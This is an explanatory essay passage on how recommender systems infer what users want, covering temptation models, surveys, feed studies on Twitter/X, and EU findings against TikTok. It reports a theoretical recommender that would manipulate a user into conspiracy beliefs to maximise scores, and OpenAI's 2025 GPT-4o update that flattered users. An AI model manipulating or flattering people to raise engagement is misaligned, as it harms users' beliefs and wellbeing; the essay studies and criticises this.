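A designer who knows how people give in to temptation can build this into the inference. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of Alice and Beth, who both prefer a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, but goes into the doughnut shop when she passes it. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop.

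Suppose a doughnut gives 6 points of pleasure at once and costs 4 soon afterwards, while the café gives 2 at once and 6 soon afterwards. The model divides any benefit or cost that is d steps away by 1 + d, which makes nearby pleasures loom large:

| Where she is | Doughnut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| Six steps from the doughnut shop and eight from the café | 6/7 − 4/8 = 0.36 | 2/9 + 6/10 = 0.82 |
| At the doughnut shop, two steps from the café | 6 − 4/2 = 4 | 2/3 + 6/4 = 2.17 |

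At the start, both women prefer the café. Alice doesn't foresee that her ranking will flip at the shop door. Beth foresees that her own will, so she expects to end up with a doughnut if she takes the short route, which is worth 0.36 to her at the start. A detour that puts the café 11 steps away is worth 2/12 + 6/13, or 0.63, so she takes it.

Evans and colleagues' program compares many possible people, who differ in their values, beliefs, self-control and carelessness, and gives more probability to those who would be likely to take the observed route. A system that assumed people make only random errors would treat Beth's detour as a mistake. In one test, the program's input was three trips by one person, who went to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once, by the longer route. The program estimated a 59% chance that the person preferred the café, while a model that did not account for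 temptation favoured the doughnuts.

Someone might bookmark a friend's page to reach it without opening the feed, which is an online equivalent of Beth's detour. The bookmark would barely affect a record of viewing time, but it is better evidence of what they want from the app than another hour of scrolling.

The researchers compared the program with human judges because the walker was fictional and had no real preferences to check. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the walker preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. That is close to the program's answer, but also to an even split.

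A detour can result from a false belief as well as from temptation. When observers didn't know what the walker knew, some thought the walker had been heading for a noodle shop without realising that it was closed. Observers gave false-belief explanations like this more often than they cited temptation. A program that left out false beliefs would therefore attribute too many detours to temptation.

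Economists are still looking for models that can be identified from choices alone. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) models a person who deliberates with some fixed probability and then picks the best option, but otherwise makes a biased, partly random choice. The paper proves that the model has a unique representation, so rich enough choice data could reveal how often the person deliberates and how they rank the options, though not how much better one option is than another.

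A single pair of options wouldn't be enough to show how often someone deliberates. A person who picks fruit over cake 52% of the time might deliberate 40% of the time, always choosing fruit when they do, and otherwise pick fruit one time in five. The same person might also never deliberate. The result assumes that deliberate choices are the right ones, so it is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

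### Setting aside suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank a person's options without estimating hidden values. They count one option as better for the person than another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available. If the person's choices conflict, they leave the ranking open unless there is a good reason to ignore some of those choices.

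Suppose a man has 20 chances to bet. He bets on all eight that come just after an advert showing the odds, and on none of the other 12. Taken together, his choices don't show whether betting or not betting is better for him. If we delete the eight, not betting comes out clearly better, and if we delete the 12 instead, betting does. Removing choices never makes the ranking less clear, so a clear ranking isn't evidence that we removed the right ones.

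Bernheim and Rangel would not count a choice as evidence of what a person wants if the person misunderstood their options, perhaps because of poor attention, memory or forecasting. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left, step into the road and get hit by a car coming from the right, though they didn't want to be hit. For addiction, they argue that drug cues disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward, so choices made near those cues should be excluded too. Researchers who think addicted people keep more control would dispute this.

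This standard excludes fewer choices than a designer might hope. Someone who knows how tired he will be and still stays up for a thriller hasn't misunderstood anything. If he had chosen the day before to go to bed on time, Bernheim and Rangel don't say which choice should count. Some people trust the earlier choice because temptation was further away, while others think people can only appreciate a pleasure properly when it is in front of them.

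Asking the man which of his choices should count doesn't fully solve this. If he answers at noon, he is again choosing away from the temptation, so his answer isn't neutral between what he wants at noon and what he wants at midnight. Asking him which answer to trust would raise the same problem.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest provisionally marking some choices as suspect and letting anyone check how much the conclusion depends on excluding them. A platform could publish its rules for discounting views, such as ignoring those that began with autoplay after midnight, and show what the feed would look like without those rules. Otherwise, a company that earns money from late-night viewing would decide in private whether to count it as evidence of what people want.

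### Asking when signals disagree

A platform can't ask users about every clip, but it can ask when their signals conflict, such as when someone watches a kind of video for hours but rates it badly. *Recommended Selves* notes that a person may have watched a video only because it was eye-catching, without preferring that kind of video to another. A short question could offer that explanation as one of the answers.

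If a platform never asks users what they want, they have to steer it by changing what they do. Suppose the music listener in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* wants calm music for work but stays four times as long with a favourite singer's songs. If the app maximises listening time, the listener has to reject the singer's songs more than three times in four before the app switches to calm music, even if they would enjoy those songs at the weekend. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) describes a recommender that people control in ordinary language, so the listener could ask for the singer only at weekends.

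Answers need discounting as well. Suppose half of the people who linger on crash clips would reject them on reflection. When asked, 80% of that half say they want fewer, but so do 20% of the others. After one such answer, the chance that the person would reject the clips on reflection is 80%. If they say the same on another day and the errors in their answers are independent, it rises to 94%. But if the 20% say it because they want to look good, they will say it every time, and asking again adds nothing. Asking on different days therefore helps correct for passing moods, but does little to correct for shame or politeness.

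A platform could limit the focusing illusion by asking how someone wants to divide the next half hour among several kinds of video, instead of asking only about accident videos. If the answers kept changing, what the person wants would remain undetermined.

### When the model of error is wrong

Most of these methods depend on some account of how people go wrong, and a bad account can be worse than none. *Human irrationality* tested this with simulated people in small decision problems. An observer had to work out which of 64 sets of values a simulated person had, and its penalty was −log P, where P was the probability it gave to the true set. An observer that ignored the behaviour and treated all 64 sets as equally likely would have a penalty of about 4.2, while one that confidently misread the behaviour and gave the true set a probability of 0.1% would have a penalty of 6.9.

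Some observers who treated a consistent bias as random error did worse than if they had made no inference at all. More data doesn't fix this, because each biased choice they observe makes them more confident in the wrong answer. Knowing the kind of bias helped even when the observer was slightly wrong about its strength.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports more optimistic results. Under certain conditions, small errors in the model of human behaviour cause only small errors in the inferred values. This held for several simulated biases and for one derived from real people's behaviour.

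The two results are compatible, and the table of films illustrates both. Assuming a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.8 changed the estimates slightly but not the order of the films. Assuming 0.5 put a lecture above a much better thriller. A designer therefore needs to know roughly what kind of mistake people are making, but doesn't need a perfect model. If a temptation model and a false-belief model fit the record equally well but lead to different recommendations, asking the person would be safer than picking a model.

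### When the system changes what people want

All six methods are meant to find out what a person wants, but a recommender can also change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to believe them if the system showed him one. He would score the first recommendation at −100 and, once he believed, each later one at +100. Ten recommendations would total −100 + 900 = 800, compared with zero for leaving him alone, so a system that maximises the sum of his scores, each based on what he wants at the time, will convert him.

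None of the methods above would reliably detect this. After his conversion, Bob may rate the videos highly, not click "See less often", come back for months, and say calmly, on several different days, that he wants to see them. He may even meet the conditions for endorsement if he is well informed in other respects.

Using Bob's original preferences avoids this problem but can create others. Carroll and colleagues borrow the case of Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became. Relying on original preferences can also keep people from changing. If Bob already believed in conspiracies when the system first learned what he wanted, it would try to keep him believing in them.

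Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards for deciding which preferences an AI system should serve, and found that all eight either encouraged undesirable influence or were too cautious. One standard uses a single "privileged" set, such as a person's preferences after correction for their biases, which is what most discounting methods try to estimate. Somebody must decide which set is right, and as Derek's case shows, serving one set can still push the person towards another. The most cautious standard lets the system act only if every version of the person it could produce would prefer the result to having no system, which keeps Bob safe but leaves the system able to do hardly anything.

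A system that optimizes only for the next click may choose clickbait. Measuring success over months can let it learn that clickbait makes people stop trusting it, but also makes it worthwhile for the system to spend weeks changing someone's tastes. Return visits are a long-term measure, so optimizing for them has both effects.

Carroll and colleagues define a system's influence by comparing what happens with what would have happened without the system. A platform could estimate its influence by giving a random group of users an unpersonalised feed, then asking them and the users of the personalised feed the same questions over time. If only the users of the personalised feed came to want conspiracy videos, personalisation would be the likely cause. The comparison wouldn't show whether the change was bad, because a good language-learning app also changes what people want.

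### The charge of paternalism

A user might reasonably object that a company has no right to decide which of their wants are real. The user chose the clip, and the company is now hiding similar ones because its model classifies them as temptations.

Anwar and colleagues reply that they don't impose any moral standard, and that a recommender can't be neutral, because ranking by clicks favours temptation when a person is torn between value and temptation. They suggest letting people choose at the start between their system and one based on engagement, and predict that people would always choose the first.

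They are right that no ranking is neutral, but they are too confident in their prediction. People might not trust the company's estimates, or might want an undemanding feed after work. The choice at the start also has the problem Bernheim and Rangel raise, because people would make it when they aren't facing the temptation. The choice would still be a useful safeguard if people could change it later, perhaps with a day's delay so that they couldn't cancel it on a momentary urge.

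Bernheim and Rangel defend their method differently, arguing that it only sets some of a person's choices against that person's other choices. They accept more outside judgement for young children and people with severe dementia, whose choices may nearly all be suspect, and suggest relying on the choices of similar people whose judgement is intact. Relying on other people's choices is reasonable when most of a person's own are unreliable, but it would insult an adult who just likes silly videos.

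The objection is strongest when a method gives a clear but wrong answer about someone. Suppose the 19-year-old who had learned to be ashamed of his attraction to men gives pictures of men a rating score of 2, while his choice score for them is 8. With the weights used earlier, the formula gives (1.4 − 1.6) / 0.5 = −0.4. This attributes all of his interest to temptation, when his ratings reflect shame. A feed that hid such pictures would enforce his family's view of him, and he might never notice that anything was missing.

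A designer can limit the harm from wrongly discounting a signal by lowering an item's rank instead of removing it, leaving search results alone, and showing people a list of what the system has discounted and why. The platform should keep that list private and let people turn the discounting off without giving a reason.

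## What happens when feeds rely less on viewing time

Researchers have tested most methods for discounting misleading signals only on simulated people or old records. Ranking by what people say they want instead of by what they do is a blunter change, but it is easier to test on real users. In November 2026, the European Commission said it wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time.

### Asking Twitter users about each tweet

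*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order, described the emotions in each one, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

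Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking, so comparing the tweets the algorithm picks with recent tweets separates the algorithm's effect from that of the person's own choices. The last column below shows the differences Milli and colleagues found as rough probabilities, assuming the answers follow bell curves.

| Outcome | Difference, in standard deviations | Chance that a tweet the algorithm chose scores higher than a recent one |
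|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | 63% |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | 58% |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 | 53% |
| Reader wants tweets like it | +0.06 | 52% |
| Reader wants tweets like it (political tweets only) | −0.18 | 45% |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Yet overall, participants liked its choices only slightly more than a plain list of recent tweets, and they liked its political choices less than that list.

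The researchers then built a third timeline from the answers. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring of the twenty or so tweets each person had judged, breaking ties at random. The tweets in this timeline were happier than those in the algorithm's, and less angry, partisan and hostile. Nobody browsed it, so the study doesn't show whether people would have enjoyed using it or come back to it.

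Ranking by readers' answers made timelines less partisan and less hostile, but nearly all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Suppose a Democrat's timeline has two tweets attacking Republicans and two attacking Democrats. If she says she wants to see only the attacks on Republicans, ranking by her answers halves the number of hostile tweets, but she still sees both attacks on Republicans.

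Agan and colleagues had found the opposite pattern with race and religion on Facebook, where people's stated interest was less biased towards their own group than the feed was. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be more deliberate than bias by race or religion. If so, many people would endorse a one-sided feed on reflection, and anyone objecting to it would have to point to its effects on public debate.

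This side effect may be avoidable. A three-point scale produces many ties, and when the researchers broke them in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and exposure to the reader's own side did not increase. The study also drew on a small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter's algorithm had already picked, while a real platform could choose from thousands, including civil ones from the other side.

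### Actual and ideal wants

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues asked people whether what they read had done them any good. They first had 898 people rate 52 news articles on how much they actually wanted to read each one and how much they would ideally want to. They then trained one set of models to predict the "actual" ratings and another to predict the "ideal" ones.

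In the main experiment, 6,488 new people reacted to 42 of the articles, and the system recommended one of the other ten. It chose by predicted actual wants for some people, by predicted ideal wants for others and at random for the rest. Participants said whether they would rather read this article or a random one. Everyone then read and rated the recommended article, so the ratings didn't come only from people who had chosen it.

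These are the results for the 2,504 people whose actual and ideal wants pointed to different articles. Every row except the first uses a seven-point scale.

| | Article chosen by actual wants | Article chosen by ideal wants |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
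| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People also said they would pay about 19% more per month for recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. Those recommendations included more personal finance tips and fewer paternity scandals.

The lost clicks cancel almost all of the "ideal" article's advantage, unless the people who skip it do something worthwhile instead. On a real platform, people who skip an article get nothing from it. If a score of 1 means no benefit, the "actual" article gives 52% of people a benefit of 2.20, or 1.14 per recommendation, while the "ideal" article gives 40% of people a benefit of 2.91, or 1.16 per recommendation.

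Both models in the experiment predicted answers to questions, so it also didn't compare statements with viewing time. Asking people what they would "ideally" read invites a respectable answer, and asking whether an article on pensions left them better off may do the same. But participants admitted to enjoying the worthier article less, so they didn't simply praise it on every question.

### The trouble with replies

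*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared X's feed with what people value in life. In a survey in September and October 2024, 715 Americans said how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring. A language model identified which of these values each post expressed. The researchers then worked out which values made a post from an account a person followed more likely to appear in that person's "For You" feed.

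A rank correlation is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if the orders are unrelated. People's own values had a rank correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted. The algorithm promoted posts about tradition, security and obeying rules, and demoted posts about caring and about protecting nature.

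The participants' own behaviour suggests a reason:

| Correlation with the person's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but they also replied to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of these actions, but X's 2023 code weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If every other action counted as much as a like, replies would make up about two-thirds of the total weight at that ratio, and about 42% at the ten-to-one ratio in the August 2026 code. An angry reply could therefore bring a person more of what they were arguing against.

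Epstein and colleagues stress that they haven't tested this explanation causally. It also rests on only about 65 replies, 6.8% of the 961 actions they recorded. A replication again found a mismatch for Democrats (−0.20) but a slight match for Republicans (0.04). Stanford HAI overstates the result in its article on the study by claiming that users are more likely to engage with posts they disagree with, since likes and reposts showed the opposite pattern.

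Deliberate signals such as replies may not be safer to rely on than viewing time. Writing a long reply takes thought, and Li and Gao wanted X to hold posts back until it predicted enough replies and quotes. But a person can reply sincerely to a post without wanting to see more posts like it. X would not solve this problem by ignoring viewing time, which the study didn't examine.

### What platforms report about surveys

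Outside researchers can rarely change a large feed, so much of the evidence on alternatives comes from companies. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on public evidence and a workshop of experts from industry and universities. It reports strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people coming back. It also concludes that platforms can improve retention further by adding measures of quality and asking users about individual posts.

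A platform might ask "How interested are you in this post?" under one post in a thousand, then train a model on the answers to predict what people would have said about the rest. The model can use viewing time as an input. It might learn, for example, that people who watch a recipe video to the end usually say they want more, while people who watch a crash clip to the end often say they don't.

A platform can rely less on viewing time in two ways. It can stop treating long views as success but still use them to predict people's survey answers, or it can ignore them altogether. The workshop's findings support adding surveys, but they don't show that a platform should discard the behavioural data that make the surveys useful.

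Companies also care about retention for their own reasons. As with the Chinese field test of "tolerance", a rise in return visits doesn't show that people were more satisfied.

### Buttons and written requests

Cunningham and colleagues found that few people use controls over ranking, but those who do give useful information. People may ignore the controls because they don't work well. *Does This Button Work?*, a 2022 Mozilla Foundation study, followed 22,722 YouTube users who had installed the foundation's browser extension. It compared people whose button presses reached YouTube with people whose presses did nothing. "Not interested" prevented only about 11% of unwanted recommendations, and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%.

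Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) got a very different result in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. They programmed fake users to watch many videos on one topic and then press "Not interested" whenever that topic appeared on the home page. This removed 88% of such recommendations on average. A program that presses the button every time, and has stopped watching the topic, gives YouTube a much clearer signal than a person who presses it twice and then watches the next clip. The team also surveyed 300 American YouTube users and found that 44% didn't know the button existed.

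Another approach is to let people state general wishes. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls that let users choose how much weight a feed gives to values such as tradition or caring. In two experiments with 141 and 250 people, the resulting feeds matched users' values and differed substantially from engagement-based feeds. *Alexandria* (2025) offers a larger library of values, and its users often asked for more knowledge (72%), usefulness (57%) and wisdom (55%). Following such requests would make a feed more worthwhile if people meant them, but duller if they were only trying to seem respectable.

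*CTRL-Rec* lets people write requests such as "I do not want to see political content after 8pm". In simplified form, it ranks items by

score = engagement score + w × match with the request

where w sets how much the request counts. Asking a language model to judge every item against every request would be too slow, so the researchers had one judge a large sample and trained a smaller system to imitate its judgements.

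Nineteen users of the film site Letterboxd tried the method for eight minutes and spent another eight using only filters for genre and decade. On a seven-point scale, they rated the ease of expressing what they wanted at 3.2 with filters alone and 6.2 with written requests. Satisfaction rose from 4.9 to 5.7, and the share of recommended films they had already seen fell from 15% to 5%. They marked about as many films as interesting with written requests as without.

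This is encouraging, but film fans with eight minutes to find a film have more reason to write a request than someone opening a feed on a bus. The researchers gave the request nearly all the weight, so the study provides little evidence about how to balance requests against behaviour. One participant kept her request vague because she didn't want "exactly what I want".

### Chat assistants and return visits

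Companies can also train chatbots, which have no feed, to keep people talking. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) did this at Chai Research, which makes chatbots for entertainment, and described it in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. They trained a reward model on signs of engagement, such as whether the user carried on after a reply, and used it to pick the chatbot's answers. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30%.

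OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company judges success by whether people leave having done what they came for, rather than by time spent or clicks. It also says the company tracks whether people return each day, week or month, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 says Claude should engage people only in the way that a trusted person who cares about them does.

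These are statements of intent, and OpenAI's own history shows how return visits can mislead. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT flatter people. Its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, partly blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (New York Times, 2025) later reported that people who tested the flattering version were more likely to come back daily, and that OpenAI released it although some staff had found it too sycophantic. It also reported that OpenAI set an internal goal in October 2025 of raising daily users by 5%.

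Return visits and explicit ratings both failed to reveal this problem and made it worse. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records how an answer feels at the time, which favors flattery. A company would learn more by asking users a week later whether the advice had helped.

### The European findings on TikTok

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks from their recommender systems. In preliminary findings on 6 February 2026, the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations, which it said put users on "autopilot". It also said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker,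 *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* summarises the findings of 6 November, which go further into how the feed learns. They concern "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches a few videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. According to the press release, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), TikTok's system treats repeated watching or liking as "positive signs of interest". The Commission is in effect objecting to the second premise, that wanting an item caused the response.

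*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that the European Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want, and that the Commission found "not interested" stops working after a while. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) says the changes would give more weight to explicit preferences, end reliance on viewing time and make controls easier to reach. TikTok told Chan's agency, the Associated Press, that the findings were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives users direct control.

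Neither set of findings is final. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. A decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of annual revenue. Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, but they keep their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. The secrecy also makes the results hard for others to check.

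The Commission has meanwhile proposed the KIDS Act, which would restrict the use of engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials say the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. Martin says it would stop platforms relying "solely" on such signals, but *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts* (Rijo, 2026) says recommenders would have to drop implicit signals for minors altogether. The act needs the support of the European Parliament and member states to become law (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*).

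### Do the experiments support the remedy?

The experiments support the Commission's account of the problem better than its proposed remedy. The Twitter and X studies both found that engagement-based feeds differ from what people say they want, and Khambatta and colleagues found that people felt better off with recommendations based on their ideals. But none of these experiments stopped a video feed from using viewing time and then checked whether people were better off. Twitter's algorithm combined ten kinds of engagement, and the X study points mainly to replies as the problem.

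Changing the ranking may also achieve less than critics hope. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months and found no significant effect on political polarisation. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* describes an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed shifted people's political opinions, but switching back to a chronological one had no comparable effect. People kept following the new accounts they had followed while using the algorithm. A feed that stopped using viewing time would likewise still have the follows and likes that built up while it used it.

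Rabbit holes are a harder problem because vulnerable people may explicitly ask for content that harms them. A teenager with an eating disorder might press "like" on weight-loss videos, search for them and ask in writing for more. A feed based on explicit preferences would show them to her. Limiting how many similar videos appear in a row would help her whichever signals the feed used.

TikTok says it already limits repetition in its feed with what it calls dispersion models. Isola (2026) notes in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the company's 2025 risk report doesn't specify how much repetition it allows. TikTok supports the report's risk rating with counts of rule-breaking videos it removed, although dispersion deals with videos that break no rules. It also measures the success of user controls by how many people adopt them, which doesn't show whether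 the controls change anyone's feed. Martin cites a Bloomberg report that TikTok had withheld such protections from a control group of about 10% of users, so the company could produce better evidence.

A feed that used only explicit preferences would also have very little information about most people, and those who state their preferences may be unusual. Suppose 30% of viewers dislike crash clips and 10% of them press a button to say so, while only 2% of the other 70% press one to ask for more. About 68% of the presses would then be complaints, and a platform that treated them as representative of all viewers would wrongly conclude that most viewers dislike the clips. Asking a random sample helps if people with different views are about equally likely to answer.

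If someone never answers, the platform needs another way to choose what to show them. If it shows whatever is popular, it relies on other people's behaviour instead of theirs. If it shows only accounts they follow, they lose the chance to find things they didn't know to ask for, and they may find the feed dull, as some of Li, Kuo and colleagues' interviewees did without personalisation.

A more cautious remedy would keep viewing time as evidence but stop rewarding the platform for increasing it. Quick skips would still count against an item, long views would help predict survey answers, and a limit on repetition would apply to everyone. The Commission could ask TikTok to compare this version with one that uses no viewing data, testing both on randomly chosen adults, and to report the results separately for people who never press a button.
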